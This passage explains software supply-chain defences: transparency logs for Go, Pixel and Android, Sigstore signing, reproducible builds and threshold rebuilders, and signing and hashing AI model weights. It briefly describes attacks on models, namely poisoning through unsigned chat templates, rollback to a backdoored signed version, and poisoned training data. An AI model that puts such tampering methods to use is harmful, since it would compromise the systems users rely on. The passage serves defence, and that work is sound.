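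The phone does not check the log itself, so an owner who wants to check has to connect it to a computer, install several developer tools and run a program that prints OK or FAILURE. In the procedure on Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, the owner reads the fingerprint and hash from the phone being checked. An altered system could presumably report the official values, and Google refers owners who want the highest confidence to a fuller procedure. Google acknowledged in *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) that most owners will never need to run the check, because Verified Boot already protects them. Verified Boot does protect against most attacks, but not against a stolen key, which is the case the log was built for.

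In 2026 Google extended the idea to software that phones update separately from the system image. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google promised a log entry for every production Android app it releases after 1 May 2026. The promise covers Google Play Services, which many other apps rely on, and Mainline modules, the parts of the operating system that Google updates through its app store. Each entry gives a file's hash, the hash type, the package name and the version number.

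Google calls a signature a "certificate of origin", because it shows whose key signed a file, and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because it shows that the publisher meant to release that file to the public. An internal test build, or a file signed by a dishonest employee or a thief, can have a valid signature but should not have a log entry. If a Google-signed app from after the cutoff is missing from the log, Google's position is that it did not intend to release the app.

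Help Net Security reports that apps last updated before 1 May do not appear in the log, so the absence of an older app proves nothing. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* also leaves out the modules that come installed on a new phone, on the grounds that the Pixel log covers them, but that is true only of Google's own phones. Billy Lau, a Google security engineer, told Help Net Security that the company is working to bring in other developers' apps.

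*Binaries Under Doormats*, an essay by davek, who is on Google's side of the project, argued that full binary transparency makes covert distribution infeasible, even when a secret court order compels the company to send one person a backdoored update. The essay also called the log "independently witnessed", but Google's documentation still describes connecting it to a public network of witnesses as a plan, and in the meantime invites outsiders to check that the log only grows. Until witnesses countersign the app log, a court that can compel a secret update might also compel Google to show the target a forked version of the log.

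### Signing with Sigstore

Google guards its own signing keys with a staff of specialists. Volunteers who publish free software often can't, and a key that has to last for years is easy to lose or leak. Sigstore, a free signing service for such projects, removes the long-lived key. Linux Foundation's *Sigstore Announces General Availability at SigstoreCon* (2022) marked its launch as a production service that October. A developer uses it as follows:

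1. Signing software on the developer's computer, such as Sigstore's own program Cosign, creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The developer logs in with an identity provider, for example a Google or GitHub account. The provider issues a signed token that names the account.
3. The software sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the account. The certificate expires within minutes.
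4. The software hashes the file and signs it with the private key.
5. It sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
6. The software discards the private key. The developer publishes the signature, certificate and proof alongside the file.

The certificate will have expired by the time somebody downloads the file months later, but a trusted timestamp shows that the signature was made during the few minutes when the certificate was valid. Automated build systems can also sign files, in which case the certificate names the project's code repository and the workflow (the scripted procedure) that ran. The log does not store the file itself.

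Anyone with an account can sign, so a valid signature is of little use unless the user knows whose it is. Suppose a laboratory signs its releases as release@lab.example. An attacker opens an account as lab-release@mail.example, alters the laboratory's file, and signs it with Sigstore. Fulcio issues a valid certificate because the attacker controls that account, and Rekor accepts the entry. The signature, certificate, timestamp and inclusion proof are all valid, but they prove only that the owner of lab-release@mail.example signed the file.

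The user therefore has to name the expected signer before checking. The verification command given in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* has two settings for this, one for the account and one for the identity provider that must have confirmed it. The provider matters because a different one might attach the same address to someone else. Sigstore can't supply the right name, so users have to get it from the laboratory's documentation or from a package site that has recorded who may publish what.

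Sigstore therefore replaces trust in a developer's key with trust in several other parties.

| Party or component | How it could fail | Where evidence would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | It lets a thief log in as the developer | A Rekor entry in the developer's name |
| Fulcio | It certifies someone who never logged in | Fulcio's certificate log, and Rekor if the attacker logs the signature |
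| Rekor's operator | It shows one user a different log | Conflicting tree heads, if anyone compares them |
| The user's verifying software | It accepts any signer | Nowhere unusual, since the entry is genuine |
| The user's list of trusted keys | An attacker swaps in other keys | Only on the user's computer |

The last row is easy to overlook. Petrov (2026) set up a private copy of Sigstore and had to put the keys of Fulcio, its certificate log and Rekor in a file and give that file to every verifying program. Anyone who can edit the file can run an imitation of the whole system.

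The developer can use the log to spot a stolen account or a false certificate, but only by reading it. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes its work on rekor-monitor, a free program that watches for a developer's identity in new entries and verifies that old ones have not changed. In December 2025, more than three years after Sigstore launched as a production service, the company's engineers were still preparing the program for production use. Developers still had to set up their own monitors, so the engineers hoped that somebody would build a hosted alert service.

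### Rekor in 2026

Most of Sigstore's signatures still go into the original version of Rekor, which dates from 2021. In October 2025 the project released a second version built on tiles and planned to move everyone to it, but in a later post it announced that its public service would keep the old log as the default "for the foreseeable future". The new version requires changes to users' software, and the coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers will require more, so the project would rather disrupt users once. The original is in maintenance mode, according to Sigstore's notes for developers.

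The delay affects witnesses because the project built support for them into the new version. It promised this support at the October release, and Sigstore's *Releases* lists "Enable log witnessing" among the changes of 10 November 2025. That entry does not show whether independent organisations now countersign the public log. Users who stay with the default log do not get this protection in any case, so they depend on monitors, which can detect a rewritten log but may miss a fork.

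Projects can opt into the new log. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool called AICR that has opted in and sends its signatures there by default. The new log is harder to monitor because it dropped the search index, which had let people look up entries by identity. Sigstore intends to replace the index with a separate service. Until then, a developer who wants to find signatures in their own name needs a monitor that reads every new entry.

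### A targeted update in each system

The main claim for all these logs is that nobody can give one person an altered version of the software without leaving evidence. This holds only if the person's device checks the log and somebody reads its entries.

| | Go checksum database | Google's Pixel and Android logs | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log records | Name, version and hashes of each public module | Hash and version of each system image, app or module | Hash, signature and signer's certificate |
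| Who checks | The go command | The phone's owner, using a computer | The user's installer or verifying software, if someone has set it up |
| When | On first download or upgrade | Whenever the owner decides to | Usually before installation |
| On a mismatch | The download or build fails | The tool prints FAILURE, but the phone keeps running | Verification fails, and the installer or user decides what to do |
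| Automatic check of the log | Yes, by default | No | Depends on the installer |

A government might order a publisher to secretly send an altered program to one journalist. A Go module's author can't do this under an existing version number, because the journalist's go command would find the wrong hash and stop. The author could put the altered code in a new version and persuade the journalist to upgrade, but that version would be in the public log. Gopherwatch, a free service described in Transparency.dev's *Go module notifications with gopherwatch.org, and more!*, would notify anyone who subscribes to the module, and subscribers could download and read the code.

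Google could mount such an attack more easily, because it runs both the database and the default proxy. It could maintain a forked log for the journalist, but it would have to recognise the journalist's computer at every request, since a single tree head from the public log would expose the fork.

Google could sign the altered version of an Android app and leave it out of the log. The phone would still run the app, because Google's instructions have the owner do the whole check on a computer. A journalist who ran the check would see FAILURE, but someone who does not know about the order has no particular reason to run it that week. Google's assurance that any one-off version will be "detectable" therefore depends on the owner running the check.

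Google could also log the altered app. The check would then print OK, and the public log would contain a hash that matches no version anyone else has received. Outsiders would struggle to find that hash, partly because the logs are large. The first of the app logs had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it. It is also normal for one version to have several hashes. In Google's example, one copy of Google Play Services consists of 11 files with the same name and version number, and the set varies from phone to phone. The duplicate test that Source Spotter applies to Go modules would therefore not work. An entry contains only the hash, so anyone who suspected an entry would still need a copy of the file to find out what had changed.

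Several package sites, including Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, have adopted Sigstore signatures, but these protect only people who install packages with software that checks them. That software can also check a signature without checking the log. pkg.go.dev (2026) lists a flaw in Cosign that made it accept signatures under expired intermediate certificates when users skipped log verification. Intermediate certificates link a signer's certificate to the authority's root.

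The journalist's altered file would pass even a full check if the publisher signed it under its usual identity and logged the signature. An ordinary Rekor entry records a file's hash but not which release the file belongs to, so two different files for one release do not show up as a duplicate, unlike in the Go database. The log would still show that the publisher had signed something that day, but to learn that it was not a normal release, somebody would have to compare the publisher's Rekor entries with its public downloads. Only the publisher routinely has a reason to make that comparison, and in this case it already knows about the altered file.

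## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilders

A log can show that everyone received the same file, but not that the file came from the publisher's public source code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that computers run. Most users install the machine code, and very few people can tell from it what the source looked like. An intruder who tampers with the compiling step can therefore put a backdoor into a program whose source is clean.

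### The attack on SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and many US government agencies used to manage their networks. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of the attack by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes malware that intruders placed on the machines where SolarWinds compiled Orion. The malware waited for the compiler to start, then swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor. It had safeguards to keep the build from failing, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and it put the original file back when the compiler finished, so developers who read the source afterwards would have seen nothing wrong.

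According to Krebs on Security (2021), an October 2019 Orion update contained the intruders' test code, and by February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds signed the backdoored software and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

The backdoored SolarWinds file had a genuine signature, and a transparency log would not have exposed the attack either, because SolarWinds believed the file was correct and would have logged it. Compiling the same source on a second, unconnected machine might have exposed the attack, because the output would have lacked the backdoor. But this comparison is informative only if two clean machines produce identical output, which they often don't do by default.

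### Why two builds of the same source differ

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, build environment and instructions gets identical output. Levsen (2026) set out these conditions in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers have worked on reproducible builds for over a decade. In his list of the usual causes of failure, timestamps appear six times and build paths twice, followed by "all the rest".

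| Cause | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A tool writes the date of the build into the program or its manual | Use a fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| File path | The compiler records the folder it worked in, such as /home/anna/app | Remove the path, or always build in the same folder |
| File order | The disk lists files in no fixed order, and the packaging tool copies that order | Sort the files first |
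| Locale | The computer's language setting changes how names sort | Fix the setting in the build instructions |
| Compiler version | A newer compiler chooses different machine instructions | Record the version and install the same one |

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) groups the remedies into three kinds. Builders can normalise a difference, for example by replacing every timestamp with the same value. Many tools now do this by reading the date from the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting instead of the clock. Builders can also make the output independent of part of the environment, such as the computer's language. When neither works, they can record the environment so that others can recreate it.

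Debian records the build environment in .buildinfo files, which list the versions of the packages installed on the build machine. Debian's *Reproducible builds* notes that the files omit several packages. Rebuilders also cannot hold a machine's processor load or disk speed constant.

When two builds differ, developers use a program called diffoscope to find the cause. Suppose two copies of a package differ because a tool wrote the build date into the manual. Diffoscope unpacks both packages, finds the one file that differs, decompresses it, and prints the two lines containing the different dates. It can also translate machine code into readable instructions, so a developer can see whether the difference is a date or new code. Some causes are obscure. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, reported in July that its developers had catalogued a font editor whose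 output varies with the time zone.

### How much of Debian reproduces

Liu and Tsai cite a reproducibility rate of over 96% for bookworm, Debian's 2023 release, on amd64, the processor type in most PCs. Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites* gives 96.9% (33,220 of 34,291 source packages), though some of the underlying results were almost three years old by spring 2026.

That figure comes from test rebuilds. Debian Wiki describes a platform that builds each package twice in a row to expose differences from timestamps, file order or randomness. The tests compare the two fresh builds with each other, not with the file Debian distributes, so they would miss a backdoor that an intruder had put into that file. The mailing-list post *Debian Buster will only be 54% reproducible* (2019) compared a test result of 92.8% with roughly 54% for the packages actually shipped, though its author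 cautioned that nobody else had verified the estimate.

Debian's newer service, reproduce.debian.net, rebuilds the shipped packages from their .buildinfo files. It covers trixie, the 2025 release, and forky, which is still in preparation.

| Debian release (amd64) | Test rebuilds | Rebuilds of shipped packages |
|---|---|---|
| buster, measured in 2019 | 92.8% | about 54% |
| trixie, measured in 2026 | 96.9% | 95.6% |
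| forky, measured in 2026 | 95.4% | 97.2% |

Forky does better in the second column, probably because the tests deliberately vary the build conditions while the rebuilders imitate the original build. The two columns also count packages differently. The amd64 figures for shipped packages leave out packages that are identical on every type of processor. Levsen reported that 91.7% of those were reproducible in trixie. Only 82.7% of trixie's amd64 security updates could be reproduced. These updates are few, but users install them most urgently.

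Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce it, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026) conceded in *Re*, a follow-up to his announcement, that there would be exceptions, and packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now.

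Debian is unusually far ahead, and PyPI, Python's main package site, is closer to the other extreme. *No Snake Oil* (2026) studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases using two automatic rebuilding tools, and only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it classes as harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9%, respectively, of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. Users of this program have to trust its rules about what is harmless, which an attacker can study, whereas checking for identical files only requires comparing two hashes.

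A build that reproduces today may also stop reproducing later. Reproducible Builds summarised a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, in which Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% still reproduced. The most common reason for failure was that a component the app needed was no longer available.

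### Requiring several rebuilders to agree

*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility protects users only if somebody rebuilds the software and the user's computer acts on the result. A rebuilder is an independent party that does the rebuilding. Most use *rebuilderd*, which watches for new packages, rebuilds each from its source and records whether the result matches the published package.

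A developer known as kpcyrd wrote repro-threshold, which checks packages as Debian's installer downloads them. Users choose which rebuilders to trust and how many must confirm a package (kpcyrd, 2025, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*). The program then asks each rebuilder for a signed statement.

Suppose a ministry trusts three rebuilders, A, B and C, and C is secretly working for an intruder. The intruder takes over the machine that builds a package and adds a backdoor to the package. A and B rebuild it from the published source, get a hash that differs from that of the distributed package, and report a mismatch. C falsely confirms a match. In another week the package is clean. A and B confirm a match, but C falsely reports a mismatch. Whether the ministry accepts the package in each case depends on how many confirmations it requires.

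| Confirmations required | Package with the backdoor | Clean package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Installs | Installs |
| 2 of 3 | Blocked | Installs |
| 3 of 3 | Blocked | Blocked |

With a threshold of two, C can neither get a bad package accepted nor block a good one. In general, with n rebuilders of whom d are dishonest, the threshold t must satisfy d < t ≤ n − d, so a suitable threshold exists only if n is at least 2d + 1. If up to f honest rebuilders may also be offline or fail to reproduce a clean package, n must be at least 2d + f + 1. For example, a ministry that wants to tolerate one dishonest rebuilder and one honest rebuilder's failure needs four rebuilders and a threshold of two.

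Unlike the witnesses who countersign a log, rebuilders do not need a majority, because an honest rebuilder confirms only a hash it has computed itself. If at most one of five rebuilders is dishonest, two confirmations are enough. This assumes that every rebuilder starts from the same source, which a log such as the Go checksum database can help ensure. Source Spotter, which audits that database, also rebuilds the Go tools and compares the results with the logged hashes.

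Rebuilding also helps detect the journalist's altered update, which could go unnoticed in a log among thousands of ordinary hashes. If the source is public, outsiders can rebuild each release and check off the hashes they obtain. The altered file's hash would be left over because no published source produces it. Rebuilders could also log their own statements, so a false confirmation made for one victim would be public and contradict the others. Levsen's talk lists this use of transparency logs as future work. Outsiders can't do any of this for programs whose source is secret, such as Google Play Services.

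The scheme is still small and experimental. Levsen counted about five rebuilders for Arch Linux, another free operating system, and five or six for Debian, and asked for more so that users would not have to put all their trust in him. If the rebuilders all run rebuilderd, a flaw in that program could affect all their results. According to the tool's documentation, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the rebuilders can also see which packages a user is interested in.

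A mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack, because a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an inconsistent build process than from tampering, according to rebuilderd's documentation. Users therefore have to exempt some packages or do without them. Repro-threshold keeps a list of packages to "blindly trust", and in kpcyrd's example the list included the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who knew about the list would target a package on it, so the last 3% of Debian matters more than its size suggests.

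Packages that stop reproducing later are less of a worry. In an exchange in cen's *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (2026), kpcyrd argued that the guarantee still holds if two trusted rebuilders confirmed the package right after its release, and that losing reproducibility later matters only to someone who wants to prove it again to an auditor.

### Malicious source code

A rebuild can show that a program matches its source, but not that the source is safe. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and then put the backdoor into the official release. Rebuilders who started from that release would have reproduced the backdoor exactly and reported a match.

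Comparing the release archive with the project's public repository might have raised suspicion, because part of the attack was in the archive but not in the repository, where other programmers would normally read the code. To make that comparison, rebuilders need to know which version of the repository a release corresponds to, and the version label is an unreliable guide. Reproducible Builds reported that Li, Jiang and colleagues tested the usual label-based methods on 2,984 Python packages and found that the methods failed for 15%.

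### A corrupt compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can find this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker can then delete both from the source. Every later copy of the compiler still carries them because an altered copy compiled it, even though the source of the compiler and the password program is clean.

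If all the rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, their builds will all contain the same backdoor, and they will report a match. Debian's .buildinfo files make this more likely because they specify the same compiler version for every rebuilder. In a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in June, Muto and Suzaki object that rebuilding may reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing.

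David A. Wheeler's reply is diverse double-compiling, which tests a suspect compiler with the help of a second one that other people wrote.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program has different bytes from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler chooses different machine instructions, but it should behave the same way.
2. Use that program to compile the same source again.
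3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is a faithful build of its source, made with a copy of itself, the two files will be identical. If it contains Thompson's alterations, they will differ, unless the second compiler inserts the same alterations. The second compiler may have other faults, even backdoors, as long as they do not affect this result. The test works only if the compiler's build is reproducible, because otherwise a timestamp alone would make the files differ.

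### Provenance statements and attested builds

Many commercial programs will not be reproducible soon. *Kettle* (2026) notes that a single non-reproducible component in the chain breaks the guarantee, and that large companies use many languages and tools. Such companies can publish a provenance statement, a signed record of the inputs and process that produced an artifact. It gives the hash of the output, the version of the source, and the build service. A common format comes from the in-toto project, which also supplies the format for rebuilders' statements.

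The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how well a publisher protects these statements. Its first build level requires a statement to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build, so that a project's own build steps cannot reach the signing key.

A provenance statement is only a claim by the builder. At SolarWinds, the infected build machine could have signed a statement naming the clean source, because it had not detected that the file had changed. Bastin and Galowicz, who work on the security tool DevGuard, argue for comparing independent builds as well. According to Reproducible Builds, they build each DevGuard release on two separate systems, one at GitHub and one on German government infrastructure, and check that the hashes match. An intruder would have to break into both systems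 to repeat the SolarWinds attack.

Publishers who cannot get matching hashes can use an attested build instead. The build runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a machine designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. A key in the hardware signs a statement identifying the build software the machine loaded, and that software reports the hashes of its source input and its output. Muto and Suzaki propose a related framework that records which files a build opens, so others can check the process without repeating it. Such a record might have revealed the swapped source file at SolarWinds.

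The fallback matters a lot for AI because repeated training runs do not give identical weights. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) conclude that a hash therefore cannot show whether a model came from the training its attestation describes. They also consider SLSA and in-toto unable to represent a model's full ancestry.

Users of an attested build have to trust the hardware's maker. They also need to know what the build software does, but the signed statement contains only its hash. Somebody has to rebuild the build software from source to connect that hash to readable code, so at least the build software still has to be reproducible.

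## Signing and logging model weights

Outsiders can check that a model's files are the ones its publisher signed, though they cannot confirm where the model came from by training it again. Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built a free tool for this, called model-signing, on top of Sigstore. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first stable version on 4 April 2025 through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In June OpenSSF turned the tool's signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other programs could use it.

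### From training to loading

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a laboratory would sign a model and how others would check it:

1. When training ends, the training software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a list of file names and hashes, called the manifest.
2. It signs and logs the manifest through Sigstore, under a developer's account or the training system's own identity.
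3. It saves the manifest, signature, certificate and inclusion proof in one small file next to the model.
4. The model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts models for download, verifies the signature at upload and can show the result on the model's page.
5. Users verify the model after downloading it, or decide to trust the hub's check.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends another check immediately before the software loads the model from disk, because somebody could have changed the files since the download. CoSAI also recommends that publishers sign as early as possible. If a laboratory signs a model only at publication, an insider can alter it between the end of training and signing. Google recommends another check before anyone trains the model further, since any model trained from a tampered one would inherit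 its faults.

A signed model may not have a log entry. As Maruseac and colleagues explain, OMS also accepts a company's own certificates or a plain pair of keys, and a publisher who uses these can skip the log. Users can still confirm who signed an unlogged model, but they cannot search the log for other versions the publisher signed.

### An example with four files

Suppose a laboratory releases a model as two weight files, a tokenizer and a chat template. (A real release would also include a configuration file.) The hashes below are invented and shortened.

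| File | Size | Hash in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 7 GB | 4c1e… |
| weights-2 | 7 GB | 9b07… |
| tokenizer | 17 MB | e2d5… |
| chat template | 5 KB | 71fa… |

A ministry downloads the model and runs the verification program, naming the laboratory's account as the expected signer. The program checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on the ministry's disk and compares the results with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if everything matches.

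| What happened after signing | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four hashes match | Succeeds |
| An attacker changed one number in weights-2 | weights-2 has a different hash | Fails |
| An attacker swapped two entries in the tokenizer | The tokenizer has a different hash | Fails |
| An attacker added an instruction to the chat template | The chat template has a different hash | Fails |
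| A volunteer corrected a typing error in the chat template | The chat template has a different hash | Fails |
| Somebody deleted the tokenizer | A listed file is missing | Fails |

The program rejects corrections as well as malicious changes, so the laboratory has to sign a new manifest whenever it edits a file. In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Red Hat engineers signed a copy of an IBM model, deleted its configuration file and verified the model again. The program returned "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch", which does not name the missing file, so a user has to compare the folder with the manifest to find out what changed.

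With a manifest, which lists the hash of each file in the model, a publisher who edits one file hashes only that file and signs the new list, and an attacker cannot mix files from different versions. Red Hat considered two simpler ways to sign a model. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the tokenizer of an old version with the weights of a new one, and every signature would be valid. If the publisher signed the whole model as one block of data, an edit to the 5-kilobyte chat template would mean hashing all the weights again.

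The manifest protects the template only if the publisher lists the template in it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases whose signature covers the weights but not the templates and other small files. The researchers concede that signing the entire release, and verifying it when the model runs, would prevent their attack. They add that this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as code that anyone may adapt.

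### Hashing hundreds of gigabytes

Checking the signature itself takes milliseconds, but hashing requires the program to read every byte of the model. Ordinary SHA-256 works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed it up. The model-signing tool can instead cut a large file into pieces, normally of 1 gigabyte, and hash them at the same time. If the pieces are C1 to Cn, the file's hash is

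H(H(C1) ‖ H(C2) ‖ … ‖ H(Cn))

For a 3-gigabyte file, three processors can each hash one piece, and the last step hashes only the 96 bytes of the three resulting hashes. The result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the publisher and the user have to use the same method and piece size.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this method on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The sizes include every file in each model's folder.

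| Model | Size | Time to hash | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.9 seconds | 16 GB per second |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.7 seconds | 28 GB per second |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 seconds | 1.6 GB per second |
| falcon-180B | 334 GB | 266 seconds | 1.3 GB per second |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes | 1.2 GB per second |

Hashing slows sharply once a model is larger than the machine's memory. Linux keeps recently read files in memory, so the program could read the smaller models from there but had to read the larger ones from disk, which is slower. At the lower speed, hashing the 800 gigabytes of Llama 4 Maverick would take about 11 minutes. Signing added roughly half a second to each of these times, mostly for contacting the log. In a separate test, a one-terabyte file took 13 minutes to hash and 69 minutes to save, so hashing added 19% to the time the publisher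 already needed to save the file.

A faster hash function would not help much with the largest models. BLAKE3, released in 2020, splits its input into 1-kilobyte pieces and combines them in a tree, which lets multiple processors share the work without any special arrangement. But Meiklejohn and colleagues expect other hash functions to perform about as well as SHA-256, because disk speed is the limit. BLAKE3 should help more when the model is already in memory or the storage is very fast.

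The time that hashing adds for a user depends mainly on when the software computes the hash. Kliukovkin (2026) tested this in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived changed the time by less than 0.1%, but hashing it afterwards raised the total to 57 minutes because the machine had to read everything back from a slow disk.

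Checking a model again at each load adds more delay. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Some systems also copy models from storage straight into a graphics processor, so the ordinary processor never handles the data. Gan and Ghodsi's program, also called Sentry, computes the hashes on the graphics processor as the model arrives, up to 269 times faster than the sequential hashing method they compared it with. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 14-gigabyte gemma-2b in under a second by sharing the work among ordinary processors, so part of Sentry's speedup is possible without a graphics processor.

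Gan and Ghodsi also reduce the computation needed to update a hash after somebody retrains part of a model. With a Merkle tree, the program recomputes only the hashes between the changed piece and the root. With a lattice hash, it adds up the hashes of all the pieces and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Suppose three layers of a model have the hashes 12, 40 and 55, and the fixed number is 100. The total is 107, so the model's hash is 7. If retraining changes the middle layer's hash from 40 to 73, the program subtracts 40 from 7 and adds 73, which gives 40. Adding 12, 73 and 55 and taking the remainder gives the same answer, but the program doesn't need to read the other two layers. Real lattice hashes add long lists of numbers instead of single numbers, because an attacker could easily forge a total this small. Each piece's hash also depends on its position, so that an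 attacker can't swap two layers without changing the sum.

These shortcuts mostly help the publisher. A user who already has a verified copy of the old version can check an update this way, but a new user still has to hash everything.

### Which attacks signing stops

Meiklejohn and colleagues see signing as a defence against tampering with a model after its publisher has finished it. The outcomes below assume that the user knows the right signer and refuses unsigned models.

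| Attack | Result of the user's check |
|---|---|
| The hub replaces a model's files | Fails |
| The hub sends one user an altered copy | Fails |
| A thief uploads a false version with a leaked hub token | Fails if the owner signs with a separate account |
| The publisher signs a special version for one user | Succeeds, but leaves an extra entry if the user requires logging |
| An attacker supplies an older signed version | Succeeds unless the user specifies the version |
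| An impostor publishes under a similar name | Succeeds for the impostor's own account |
| Somebody poisons the training data or sabotages the training | Succeeds |
| The publisher lies about the model | Succeeds |

If users accept unsigned models, the whole defence fails, because an attacker who controls the storage can simply delete the signature file.

The most convenient way to sign a model removes the protection that a separate signing account gives against a leaked token. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, a model hub that Google owns, which automatically signs each uploaded model under the author's Kaggle account. Authors do not have to learn anything new, but a thief who can upload in an author's name would presumably get a valid signature too. The hub also vouches for the account, so a dishonest hub could sign a false model in anybody's name. Sigstore's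 log would still record each of these signatures, and an author who reads the log could find one they never made.

Google claims that the public log makes split-view attacks impossible, "so any user would get the exact same model". The claim holds against a dishonest hub, but a publisher can still sign and log a special version, as with the journalist's altered file. Outsiders could spot the extra entry if a laboratory signed only the few models it publishes each year. But if the laboratory follows the advice to sign during training, it may also log many versions that it never releases, and an extra entry among them would look normal.

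The log helps more against a rogue employee who signs a model without permission, because the company has a reason to look at the log. The company can find the signature there afterwards, but the signature check will have succeeded for anyone who downloaded the model in the meantime. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it claims that the log stops such an insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it.

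Kliukovkin points out that an attacker may not need a false signature. Suppose a laboratory fixes a backdoor in version 2 of its model. An attacker who controls the download site can offer version 1 again, and its signature will still be valid. The attacker could also substitute a different model from the same laboratory. Users can prevent most of this by checking the model's name and version as well as the signer, but they then need a reliable way to learn which version is the latest, a question Kliukovkin leaves open.

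Kaggle's users still have to know which account is Meta's, so OpenSSF goes too far when it claims that they no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account.

### Who signs and who checks

Publishers adopted earlier signing methods only where a site required them. Hugging Face lets authors sign their changes with PGP, a system in which authors manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models on the site used this option. PyPI, Python's package site, dropped support for optional PGP signatures in 2023 because few authors used them and nobody could verify many of those that existed. Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, requires signatures, and its authors provide them.

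According to CoSAI's guide, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature, and NGC was the first major hub to do this. NVIDIA marks these models with a "Signed Models" badge. Signing every model was easier for NVIDIA than it would be for an open hub, because NVIDIA both publishes the models and runs the catalogue, so it did not have to persuade thousands of authors. NVIDIA has since used the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that AI systems follow, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

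Few of the programs people use to run models check these signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's own software for running models, automatically compares each downloaded file with an expected checksum, which catches damaged downloads. To verify who signed the model, the user has to install the model-signing tool and run it separately. IBM's customers also verify signatures by hand.

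Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers, found in July 2026 that verifying models in serving software still required manual work. KServe downloads a model after the rest of the system has approved the job, so approval happens without checking the model's files. He has proposed that KServe check signatures during the download and refuse to start if a signature is missing or wrong. The proposal, which the project was still reviewing at the time, also includes a warning mode that lets unverified models run. He intends this mode only as a temporary step for companies that still have unsigned models, and stresses that it provides no security.

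KServe would also check the files only once. If another program on the same server altered them afterwards, KServe would not detect the change, and it would reload them without checking when the model restarted.

Model hubs have put more work into scanning than into signing. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several hubs and found that only Hugging Face actively scanned uploads for malware and leaked passwords. A scan can catch known malicious code, but it does not show who made the model. Scanning matters because some model files use pickle, a format that can run code as soon as the user opens the file. For the same reason, a signature check has to finish before the model loads.

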